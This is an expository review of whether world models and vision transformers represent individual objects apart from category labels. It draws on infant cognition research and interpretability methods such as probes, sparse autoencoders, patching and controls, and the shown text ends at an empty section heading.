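# Whether learned world models represent objects and agents apart from category labels

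## World models, individual objects and categories

A world model is a neural network, or part of one, that encodes the state of an environment and predicts how it will change. Engineers train world models on video, games and robot data, and use them to plan actions or generate scenes. A network can encode the objects in a scene by category and location ("a car here, a bus there"), and can also encode them as individuals, each with its own history ("this car, which was over there a moment ago"). Researchers who study the internals of these networks disagree about how far they encode objects as individuals.

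Training a model to predict video frames gives it a reason to track individual objects in some scenes but not in others. If two identical red cars drive behind a parked bus and come out on the far side, a model that encodes only "red car" can predict that two red cars will reappear, one after the other. But it can't tell which is which, since one may have overtaken the other behind the bus. This matters if one car was braking for a parking space when it went behind the bus, because a good forecast of the next few seconds has to attach the braking to the right car. If both cars move in the same way, however, swapping them changes no pixel of any later frame, so mixing them up does not increase the model's prediction error.

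### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", offer a definition that experimenters can test. Call the world W (here, the street). A camera, α, turns it into the input X (the video), and the network f turns X into an output Y (the predicted frames). Now cut the network at some layer and call the space of activations there Z, an activation being the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or one part of it. The network is then two functions in a row: f₁ from X to Z, and f₂ from Z to Y. Z contains a world model M if some simple function g takes the activations to M and gives the same answer as a direct description of the world, φ₁, would give:

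φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is a real living room and M is the robot's state on a floor plan. For the street, M might be a list of places that hold a red car, or a list in which each car keeps its own number as it moves. A network can contain the first list without containing the second.

The function g has to be simple, for instance linear, because a complicated enough g could compute M itself and would then reveal little about the network. In practice g is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a property from a frozen network's activations. Li and colleagues add three conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input. The position of a red patch on a grey road nearly fails this condition because the pixels almost give it directly, whereas the frame that shows the cars coming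 out from behind the bus doesn't show which car went behind it first. The model is *emergent* if M can't be read simply from the output either, since otherwise the task itself would force the network to encode M. It is *causal* if M affects the network's later computation.

Li and colleagues illustrate why that last condition matters by imagining a layer with two parts, where one part contains a world model and the rest of the network uses only the other. A probe could find the world model, but this would explain nothing about the network's behaviour. Researchers can address this problem by intervening on an activation and observing what the model then predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the text. When the researchers fixed that neuron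 at zero, the network wrote negative completions, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive completions.

The definition concerns the encoding of a state and leaves the simulation of actions to later work. Engineers often use "world model" for the whole predictive network, and such a network, as Li and colleagues point out, need not contain an M in their sense. Several designs go by the name:

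- A recurrent world model carries a state vector from one moment to the next and updates it with each observation.
- A token-based model turns frames into discrete codes and predicts the codes to come, much as a language model predicts words.
- A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps until a plausible next frame or clip is left.
- A latent-predictive model, such as the JEPA design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts the activations that an encoder would compute for a missing or later part of the input, and leaves the pixels alone.

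### Individuating an object and identifying its kind

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished "which one" from "what kind" in human vision. Individuating an object means registering it as one distinct thing that persists, while identifying it means representing it under a description, such as "car". Kaldy and Leslie (2005) credit Leslie, Xu, Tremoulet and Scholl with bringing this distinction from work on adult attention into infancy research in 1998. According to Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013), individuation lets people answer questions like "Is this car the same car I saw driving over there a moment ago?" They say people can use where the object was and when, its properties, and its kind to answer them. Two identical red cars share the same properties and kind, so people can only tell them apart by their paths.

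One influential idea about how people do this is the object file, which Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs described at length in 1992. An object file is a temporary record that the visual system opens for an object, keeps attached to it as it moves, and updates with information about it. The file can stay open while the description changes, as when someone takes the same moving speck in the sky for a bird, then for a plane. In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside frames, the frames moved, and viewers named a letter faster if it reappeared in its original frame. According to *Object files can be purely episodic* (2007), tracking may rely mainly on records of place and time that include only some of an object's features.

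Zenon Pylyshyn's visual indexes hold even less information. Like a pointing finger, an index picks out a thing and stays on it without describing it. The evidence comes from multiple-object tracking, a task that Pylyshyn and Storm introduced in 1988. Several identical shapes appear on a screen, a cue marks some of them, and then they all move independently while the viewer tries to keep track of the marked ones. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, take success at this task to show that people can follow individuals by their history in space and time alone, before identifying them as anything. Their example is two identical red squares in different places. Either idea could guide a search inside a network. An object file would include the object's colour and speed, whereas an index would only tie certain activations together as belonging to one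 object.

Representing objects apart from category labels means representing them apart from kinds such as car and ball, but it may still require a general notion of an object. Philosophers use the word "sortal" for a concept that determines what counts as one thing and as the same thing again. For example, "How many are there in a pack of cards?" has no definite answer until someone specifies cards or suits. Xu and Carey (1996), who use this example in *Infants' Metaphysics*, hold that "bounded physical object" is itself a sortal, with purely spatial and temporal criteria. They also borrow a case from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, in which a machine crushes a junk car. The matter follows an unbroken path, but at some point there is no longer a car, only a lump of metal and plastic. So the individual that persists under "object" is not always the one that persists under "car".

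### The infant experiments

Xu and Carey tested whether infants have that general notion before the particular ones. They measured how long infants looked at different outcomes, because infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. In one experiment, 10-month-olds saw two screens with a gap between them. A toy came out from behind the left screen and went back, then an identical toy did the same on the right, and nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked for an average of 9.3 seconds if there was one toy and 7.5 seconds if there were two. Much as in the case of the red cars, the toys did not differ in kind or appearance, so the infants had apparently inferred two objects from the paths alone.

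The next experiment used a single wide screen and two different toys. A yellow duck came out on one side and went back, then a white ball did the same on the other side, over and over. Adults conclude at once that there are at least two toys. Infants prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one, so Xu and Carey compared each group with a baseline in which infants saw only the outcomes. They also ran a condition in which infants first saw both toys side by side, and a later experiment with 12-month-olds and more familiar objects (a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book).

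| Age and what the infants saw beforehand | One object revealed | Two objects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, outcomes only (baseline) | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| 10 months, different toys in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 10 months, both toys side by side first | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |
| 12 months, baseline trials | 8.1 s | 11.5 s |
| 12 months, different objects in turn | 8.7 s | 7.7 s |

Ten-month-old infants who saw a duck and a ball one at a time kept their preference for two objects, as if they had not seen the toys. Seeing the toys together removed the preference. By 12 months, the difference between the toys was enough to remove it even when they appeared one at a time, although Xu and Carey could not say whether the older infants relied on kind or only on shape.

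A further experiment suggests that the younger infants had noticed the difference between a duck and a ball. Infants who repeatedly saw identical toys lost interest, while infants who saw a duck and a ball alternate did not. They had registered the difference but still had not represented the toys as two individuals. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for work on networks. Activations that differ between ducks and balls are evidence that a network encodes a difference in properties, but showing that it tracks two objects requires separate evidence.

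Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, disputed the conclusion that 10-month-olds cannot use features to tell objects apart. Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024), in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*, review the simpler tasks that followed. In one, a block goes behind a screen, a ball comes out and stays in view, and the screen drops to reveal no block. Infants of 5.5 to 9 months detect that something is wrong. Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), in *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*, called the rationale of the original task incorrect because infants often realise that two objects are behind the screen and still fail to react when only one turns up.

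*Catastrophic Individuation Failures in Infancy* (Stavans, Lin and colleagues, 2018) explains why categories matter to infants by proposing two systems, one that keeps object files and one that reasons about physical events. Distinct category descriptions serve as tags that let the two systems exchange information about the same objects, and without tags the infant has no expectation at all. Twelve-month-olds who had seen two red cups with different patterns in turn were not surprised to find one cup, or even none. The rival "kind account" holds that categories matter because they tell the infant which properties are permanent. Lin and colleagues tested the two accounts by supplying descriptions too thin or too temporary to convey which properties are permanent. Fourteen-month-olds succeeded in individuating objects that differed only in their features once they had seen one object support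 the other, and 9-month-olds succeeded after seeing each object in an array of similarly shaped ones. Both results favour the two-system account. *Why Not Just Features?* (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer, 2020) argues that learning about features may explain the infants' behaviour without any individuated objects.

Most of this work is compatible with the distinction between individuating and identifying objects, but the well-known failure at 10 months now looks like weak evidence that infants lack the relevant representations. An infant or a network may represent two objects and still fail a task because of how the task draws on that representation. The two-system account also holds that infants use categories as one way to keep individuals apart, so representing individuals and representing categories need not be independent, even in a system that does both.

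### Four senses of "apart from"

For a network the phrase has to be more exact. Consider the activation for one object just after it has come out from behind the bus, and split it into parts:

z = u(c) + v(i) + w(c, i)

Here c is the object's category and i is the individual, such as the first or second object that went in. u depends only on the category, v only on the individual, and w on the combination of the two. Real activations also carry position, lighting and much else, which a good test has to control for. "Apart from category" can then mean any of the following.

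1. *Individuals are decodable within a category.* A probe recovers i while c stays the same. It can tell which red car went in first, including on the occasions when one overtook the other. This is a same-class test, and either v or w could supply the answer.
2. *The readout carries over to new categories.* A probe that researchers fitted only on cars also works on balls or dogs. For this the network needs a shared part, v.
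3. *The two kinds of information lie in different subspaces*, that is, along separate sets of directions in the space of activations. If researchers delete every direction that carries category, the probe can still tell the cars apart.
4. *One can be edited without the other.* An intervention on v exchanges the predicted futures of the two cars, so that the other one now brakes, and both remain red cars. An intervention on u turns a car into a van that keeps its path and its past.

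A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If its training video was nearly all traffic, it might tell individual cars apart in a way that works only for cars. It would pass the same-class test, but the probe would drop to chance when two identical footballs rolled behind the bus. In another model, the direction for "went in first" might be common to cars and footballs but partly overlap with the direction for "car". The readout would work for both, but deleting category information would damage it. Overlap does not rule out clean editing, since a careful enough change can move one quantity and hold the other still. Separate subspaces do not guarantee that the model uses the information in them. If later layers never read the part that marks the individual, exchanging the two cars' codes will not change the predicted frames.

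A model can also use position to tell objects apart without representing them as individuals. It might encode only colour and kind in one subspace and position in another. While two cars of the same colour and kind are in view, their positions distinguish them, and a careless same-class test would count this as success. Once a bus has hidden the cars and their order may have changed, the model can't tell which is which.

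Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to interpret such results, and there are three main positions. The first is that the separation between individual objects and categories emerges in ordinary training, because a network that learns to predict enough of the world comes to encode individual objects without anyone designing it to. The second is that probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions) mostly detect nearness, appearance and category, which together can be enough to pass many tests for individual objects. The third is that the separation has to be built in, typically through an architecture that reserves a vector, called a slot, for each object.

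## How probes and sparse autoencoders look for objects, and how category gets mixed in

Researchers can look for objects inside a frozen network by training a probe to read a chosen property, by training a sparse autoencoder to break activations into recurring parts, or by changing an activation to see how the model's predictions change. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs these methods on several kinds of world model using the same few operations: reading an activation, overwriting it if necessary, and observing the effect. Each method can convincingly appear to find objects in a network that encodes only their categories, so researchers need comparisons to interpret the results.

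### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a world model encodes how far along the street a car is. They run the model on many video frames, save the activation z that one layer computes for each frame, and record the car's true position y. They then fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that the estimate

ŷ = w·z + b

comes as close as possible to y on most of the frames, perhaps 80%. The network itself stays fixed. Finally, they test the fitted probe on the other 20%. If neighbouring frames of one clip fall on both sides of the split, the probe can do well by memorising the clip, so it is safer to keep whole clips together.

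The usual score for a quantity like position is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with the errors of always guessing the average, ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For a numerical property, a perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and doing worse than that scores below 0. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a car is in view, researchers report accuracy or AUC. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. Concept activation vectors, which some researchers use to explain models in human terms, are directions taken from a linear yes-or-no classifier.

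In a typical example, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) probes LeWorldModel, a latent-predictive world model, in an environment where an agent moves around two rooms with a door between them. A linear probe fitted on 80% of 4,000 frames recovered the agent's position in the remaining frames with an R² of 0.9977. A small nonlinear network reached 0.9994, so the linear probe missed almost nothing. This is strong evidence that the model encodes position. But the environment has only one agent, so the result can't show whether the model encodes "this agent is here" or only "an agent is here".

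### Pairwise probes

Unlike a position, "the first car" has no fixed meaning across videos, because a network could mark the two cars in one scene with any two codes and use quite different codes in the next. Probes for binding therefore often take the activations of two image patches, x and y, and predict whether both belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) compared several such probes on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch draw information from the others.

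The simplest pairwise probe adds the two activations after weighting them:

σ(w·x + w·y + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probe can't detect sameness even in a simple case. If the network codes every patch of one car as +1 and every patch of another car as −1, two patches from the same car add up to +2 or −2, and two patches from different cars add up to 0. No single threshold can separate 0 from both +2 and −2. Multiplying the codes solves the problem, because the product is +1 for any pair from the same car and −1 for any pair from different cars.

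Li, Salehi and colleagues therefore used a probe that multiplies:

σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ each reduce an activation to a shorter list of numbers. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and applies σ. W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, so the order of the patches doesn't affect the answer. Longer lists can distinguish more objects. For example, if three codes point 120 degrees apart on a plane, each has a product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others, so one threshold again separates matching codes from different ones.

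A transformer's attention uses a score of the same form. Each patch has a query and a key, and the product of one patch's query with another's key helps determine how much information passes between them. Later layers could therefore use sameness in much the same form as the probe reads it.

However, the formula does not favour individuals over categories. If +1 stands for "car" and −1 for "bus", the same probe perfectly separates the patches of a car from those of a bus, and it fails only when it has to separate two cars.

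### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the property that its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from a few of them. In the version that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe for image patches, the encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers, f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

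f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

ReLU, a common choice of activation function, sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of f gives the strength of that feature on this patch. A patch showing the lower edge of a parked car might come out as 3 times one direction, 1.5 times another and nothing else, even though the dictionary holds thousands. Training usually minimises

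‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, while the second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and usually a worse reconstruction. Another common design keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero.

This procedure doesn't name the features, so researchers usually name them by looking at the images that activate each one most. Chiaburu and colleagues automated this. A captioning model described each patch, and a language model proposed an explanation of the feature from the captions and activations for five images that activated it strongly. A language model then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Standard measures of an SAE's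 quality, including sparsity and reconstruction error, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. An SAE can therefore do well on its training objective without producing features that people can recognise.

SAEs may also find categories more readily than individuals. The dictionary is the same for every input, so a direction reduces the total error most if it is useful on many of them. "Car" and "red" recur throughout a collection of traffic videos, but a particular red car may appear in only one clip. A feature could still help represent individuals if the network marked them in a general way, such as "the first object to go behind something". But if nearly all the moving objects in the data are cars, someone looking at the images that most activate this feature will probably call it a car feature.

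### Interventions

A probe or an SAE can find information that the rest of the network ignores. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four variants of a world model on a planning task called PushT. Linear probes recovered the state about equally well from all four variants. They also recovered the action about equally well, whether they used the current and next activations or the current and goal activations. R² differed by less than 0.03 in each case. But planning succeeded in 49% of attempts with the weakest variant and 93% with the strongest.

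Researchers intervene on activations to find out what the model uses. They can add a direction v to an activation, so that z becomes z + αv, with α setting the size of the change. They can also set part of an activation to zero, add noise to it, or replace it with an activation from another run, which they call patching. Challagundla and colleagues measure the effect of a patch by comparing three runs, one clean, one with a corrupted input, and one with the corrupted input and a clean activation copied in:

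recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the model predicts that a car will end up 40 metres down the road in the clean run, 10 metres in the corrupted run and 34 metres in the patched run. The recovery is (34 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 0.8, so the copied activation carries most of the information the prediction depends on. Their library limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a patch that makes the prediction worse scores 0, the same as one that does nothing.

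With a world model, a researcher can also replay a recorded sequence, change an activation partway through and compare the predicted futures. For the two red cars, swapping the parts of the activation that seem to mark them as individuals should swap their predicted futures and leave the road and the bus unchanged. If the predicted frames only blur, the edit has disrupted the prediction without showing what the activation encodes.

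### How category alone can score 90%

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pairs of patches, 274 pairs come from the same object and 726 from different objects, the same proportions as in the data that Li, Salehi and colleagues used. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 726 pairs involve two objects of the same category, such as two cars. The table shows how many pairs each of three imaginary readouts classifies correctly.

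| Type of pair | Pairs | Always answers "different" | Compares categories only | Distinguishes individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object | 274 | 0 | 274 | 274 |
| Different objects, different categories | 626 | 626 | 626 | 626 |
| Different objects, same category | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total correct | 1,000 | 726 | 900 | 1,000 |

The readout that compares categories is 90% accurate ((274 + 626)/1,000), even though it is wrong about every pair of cars. High accuracy on such a test is therefore not enough to show that a network represents individuals.

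Real datasets may contain even fewer pairs from two objects of the same category. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructed the sampling method of Li, Salehi and colleagues and found that only 1.0% of pairs were of this kind. If comparing categories gave the right answer on all the other pairs, it would be right 99% of the time. On a different set of images, with the same kind of mixed pairs, category agreement alone reached an AUC of 0.948. The hypothetical category readout in the table would score 0.93.

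Li, Salehi and colleagues compared their pairwise probe, which reached 90.2%, with a method based on category. They trained a classifier to give each patch a probability for every category, then scored each pair of patches by how well their probabilities agreed. The pairwise probe did better. This is some evidence of information beyond category, but the classifier makes mistakes, and the pairwise probe may only have detected category more accurately.

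Distance causes a similar problem, since nearby patches usually belong to the same object. When *Objects as Addresses* considered only pairs within one category, the distance between patches alone gave an AUC of 0.79. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tried to remove appearance as a cue by training probes on images with two identical blobs, which have the same category and colour. They then broke up the blobs' outlines by rotating each patch or moving an object's patches around. Accuracy fell but stayed far above the 50.1% that a probe would get by always giving the more common answer. They attribute the remaining success to other grouping cues, such as proximity.

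A dataset with only one object of each kind or colour cannot show whether a model represents the individual object or just its kind or colour. If every clip shows one red ball and one blue cube, "the red one" and "this one" always refer to the same thing. Even if the model encoded only colour and place, a probe could follow the ball perfectly, an SAE feature could stay active for it throughout the clip, and an edit could move it without affecting the cube. More clips of the same sort would not help, because both interpretations would predict the same results in all of them.

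### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers use several controls to exclude these simpler explanations.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Fits the same probe to the pixels | The input already gives the answer in a simple form |
| Untrained network | Fits the probe to the same architecture with random weights | The architecture makes the answer readable without any learning |
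| Shuffled labels | Fits the probe again after mixing up the answers | Chance, or a leak between training and test data |
| Control task | Gives each type of item a fixed but random answer | The probe succeeds by memorising |
| Small probe | Limits the probe's size or weights | The probe computes the property itself |
| Same-class test | Compares only objects of one category | Category gives the answer |
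| Matching | Balances distance and size between "same" and "different" pairs | Nearness or size gives the answer |
| Held-out categories | Fits the probe on some categories and tests it on others | The readout works only for familiar kinds |
| Random-direction edit | Makes an equally large change in a random direction | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |

An untrained network is a surprisingly strong baseline for a probe. A wide layer with random weights computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them often comes close to the property being probed. In the experiments in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), linear probes worked as well on a wide enough random network as on a trained one. *RigidBench* (2026), which tests the physics of video-generation models, reports a similar problem. Those models start from noisy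 video and clean it up step by step. At one noise level, probes read the positions of objects almost as well from a random network as from the trained ones, though the trained models were clearly ahead at the other levels. A nonlinear probe narrowed the difference. The gap between the trained and the random network is therefore more informative than the trained network's score alone.

Training a probe on shuffled labels gives a baseline for how well it scores when there is nothing real to learn. In *RigidBench*, shuffling brought R² near 0 and AUC near 0.5. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets, so 100% means the probe did no better than the control. But shuffling every label breaks its link with category as well as with individuals, so a probe that uses only category information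 will pass this test easily.

A more careful shuffle keeps the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether copying in an activation from a language model's reasoning will recover an answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could predict well using position alone. One control shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it.

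The same idea would work for pairs of patches. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a researcher would shuffle "same" and "different" only among the 374 pairs that share a category. The control probe could still score 90% by learning to answer "same" whenever the categories match. A real probe that also scored 90% would have no advantage over it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a flexible probe may learn a task the network has not learned. They were testing whether a language model encodes parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

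| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes look equally good on real accuracy alone. But the large network could memorise nearly all the random tags, so its high score is weak evidence about the language model. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its real accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

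*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends measuring selectivity, and notes that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe used the property or something spurious. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the underlying assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although its other experiments had suggested otherwise. The objection has some merit, since a network that encodes which word it is reading already supplies most of the information the control task needs. Similarly, a network that encodes categories well would help a probe learn random labels for those categories.

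Repeating a measurement with different probes is also useful. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) uses three types of probe to measure how the probe's score falls as two patches of one object get further apart. The score fell with all three, but in one model the fall was more than twice as large with one type as with another. The effect seems to come from the network, though its size depends partly on the probe.

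None of these checks on the probe removes category or nearness as a cue. Removing them requires choosing the pairs differently. *Objects as Addresses* compares pairs of patches on one zebra with pairs on two different zebras in the same photograph. For each spacing between patches on one zebra, such as three steps in one direction and one in the other, the test includes an equal number of pairs with the same spacing across two zebras. Category can't distinguish the two kinds of pairs because every patch is on a zebra, and matching the spacing lowers the AUC from nearness from 0.79 to chance.

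Singal also matches objects by size, which changed one of the results. Among objects of similar size, partly hidden ones held together in the network no better than fully visible ones. Without this matching, they had appeared to hold together 8 to 10 points better, but the hidden objects in that dataset tended to be larger and more central. Singal also trains on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, because otherwise a probe could do well by answering "different" every time.

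Even a well-matched test on photographs can't entirely remove position as a cue. Li, Salehi and colleagues prove that a transformer layer's attention gives identical outputs for two patches with identical content and the same position signal. A network can therefore distinguish two identical cars in a photograph only by their positions. Showing that it follows each car as an individual requires video, preferably with the cars out of sight for part of it.

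Singal keeps the probe's training and test images separate, but this doesn't keep their categories separate. *Objects as Addresses* comes closer to testing on held-out categories, because it uses one dataset to choose which parts of a network to examine, then uses those same parts on other datasets that label more kinds of object.

Edits need a control, since any large enough change to an activation will alter what a network does. *Objects as Addresses* used photographs of several people and edited one attention head, a unit that determines where each patch draws its information from. The edit changed the query of a patch on person A so that part of it matched the query of a patch on person B. The share of attention going to B minus the share going to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Equally large changes in random directions that left that part of the query alone gave −0.49, so the effect came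 from the direction of the change, not just its size. Selected heads in later layers still favoured person A, however, which suggests that the edit redirected one head without changing which person the rest of the network assigned the patch to.

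## The case that ordinary training produces object representations independent of category

Correctly grouping the patches that belong to the same car would reduce a world model's prediction error, even though nobody labels those patches for it. Suppose a braking car covers 60 patches of a video frame. A network that groups them can estimate one motion from the clearest patches and apply it to the blurred ones, instead of estimating 60 motions separately. Grouping by category would fail if a car in the next lane kept its speed, because the network would mix the two cars' motions. Grouping by object also works for a football or a dog, so training on varied video should favour one general way of grouping over a separate one for each category.

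Some cognitive scientists have argued that transformers can't represent which parts of an image belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues list their objections, including that transformers have no mechanism for grouping attributes flexibly and no recurrence, which would let a network refine a grouping over several passes. They reply that attention could use a signal for "same object" to draw information from the right patches, and that training can strengthen the signal whenever this improves the output.

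### Same-object information in image encoders

Li, Salehi and colleagues looked for this signal, which they call IsSameObject, in seven vision transformers. They used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with outlines and category labels for individual objects. They trained separate probes for each layer. In each training pass, they drew 64 of an image's 1,369 patches and fitted the probes to the pairs among those patches.

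The encoders differ mainly in their training task. DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different crops and altered versions of the same picture. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and the supervised model learns to name the main object in a picture. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns to fill in the pixels of missing patches.

| Encoder | Depth of best layer (1 = last) | Best accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed |
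|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 59% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 51% |
| Supervised | 0.39 | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 0.13 | 76.3% | 14% |

The baseline always answers "different" and scores 72.6%. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the pairwise probe removes.

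On DINOv2-Large, the pairwise probe also beat the alternatives from the middle layers onward. A threshold on the distance between two patches' activations reached only 77.2% accuracy. Another probe assigned each patch to one of a fixed set of object identities and checked whether two patches matched. It did worse than the pairwise probe, perhaps because sorting patches into discrete identities loses information. The paper plots that probe's accuracy across layers but doesn't give a number for the gap.

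All seven networks are image encoders that process one photograph at a time and do not predict what happens next, so these results are only indirect evidence about world models. The results are relevant because some world models build on such encoders. DINO-WM, for example, predicts the activations DINOv2 would compute for a future frame. If those activations mark which patches belong together, the predictor receives that information in its input and has to reproduce it in its output.

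The result for MAE is a problem for the argument from prediction, since filling in missing patches is the closest of these tasks to predicting a missing frame. Li, Salehi and colleagues take it to show that binding depends on the training task and doesn't come automatically with the architecture. They suggest that DINOv2 does well because different crops of a picture often contain the same objects, which favours stable activations for an object. But captions and labels name objects, so CLIP and the supervised model had category information to learn from. Singal likewise found a signal near chance in MAE (an AUC of 0.54). In the other encoders, the signal fades with distance and is less reliable for two objects of the same class.

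*Objects as Addresses* found much better separation in MAE by looking inside its attention heads. With category and spacing matched, attention in MAE's selected head distinguished two individuals with an AUC of 0.81, level with the best of the seven other encoders. Comparing the patches' full activations gave 0.62. A head compares queries and keys in the same mathematical form as the pairwise probe, so it isn't clear why the trained probes missed this separation. The studies used different sizes of MAE and different pairs of patches, which may be part of the reason. Whatever the reason, MAE's 76.3% now looks like weak evidence that training a model to fill in missing patches fails to produce object representations.

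### What marks a patch as part of an individual

The attention heads in *Objects as Addresses* distinguish individuals by where their patches draw information from. The paper defines a patch's address as the average of the locations it attends to, weighted by how much attention each receives. Patches on one zebra tend to share an address that differs from the one shared by patches on the next zebra.

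Two tests on DINOv2 make it unlikely that the address reflects only appearance. In the first, the researchers pasted pixel-identical copies of a zebra onto a background. Each copy had its own address, and when they moved one copy, its address moved with it while the other's barely changed. In the second, they compared pairs of different body parts, such as a head and a torso, from either one person or two. Addresses distinguished same-person pairs from two-person pairs with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the full activations. Patches that look different can therefore share an address if they belong to the same individual.

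But an address is still a location, and it works much like one of Pylyshyn's visual indexes, which pick out a thing without describing it. These tests used still images, so they can't show whether the network would keep the same index on a zebra as it walked behind a tree.

Li, Salehi and colleagues describe the mark differently. They assume that the activation h of a patch x is a sum of two parts:

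h(x) = f(x) + b(x)

They call f the feature part, meaning attributes such as texture and shape. The binding part, b, carries the information about which other patches belong to the same object. If A and B are identical cars, matching patches on them have nearly the same attributes, so subtracting one activation from the other should leave only the difference in binding:

h(x_A) − h(x_B) ≈ b(x_A) − b(x_B)

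They tried this with four identical red cars, subtracting car A's activations from those of each of the others. The differences formed three distinct clusters, one for each of the other cars, along only three directions. This suggests that all the patches of a car carry roughly the same mark. But the method counts any difference in position as part of b, so a network that encoded only each car's position could produce similar clusters.

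Position probably does help the network tell identical objects apart. In another test image, with two identical red cars, a red car of a different make and a red boat, the early layers of DINOv2-Large grouped patches by surface appearance and the middle layers separated the individual objects. Later layers increasingly represented all the red cars as one object. In a simpler image, the probe distinguished two identical cars before layer 12, but by the last of the 24 layers it gave many pairs of patches from different cars a score near 1, as if they belonged to the same object. The network's information about each patch's position also declined in the late layers, and a position probe's error rose markedly at layer 21.

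The 90.2% accuracy comes from layer 18, where the representations of identical cars have already begun to merge. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while the network gets worse at separating individuals of one category. A world model that predicts an encoder's final activations may also be working with representations in which identical objects have partly merged. But some heads keep identical objects apart until late layers. In *Objects as Addresses*, the identical zebras still had separate addresses at layer 10 of 12.

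Li, Salehi and colleagues tested whether the binding part, b, has any effect by changing it at layer 18. They either shuffled b between patches or used the true object outlines to move each patch's b towards the average for its object. Then they retrained simple readouts to divide the image by category or by individual object. The overlap scores below are the area that the predicted and true regions share, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

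| Change to the binding part | Overlap by category | Overlap by individual | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Shuffled for half the patches | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| Shuffled for all patches | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91% | 36.37% | not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59% | 37.02% | not measured |

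The rise in training loss fits the idea that binding helps the network with the task it learned. But the evidence is limited. Li, Salehi and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks, and shuffling b also disturbs anything else that lies along the same directions. An equally large shuffle along other directions would help separate these effects.

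### Which attributes go together

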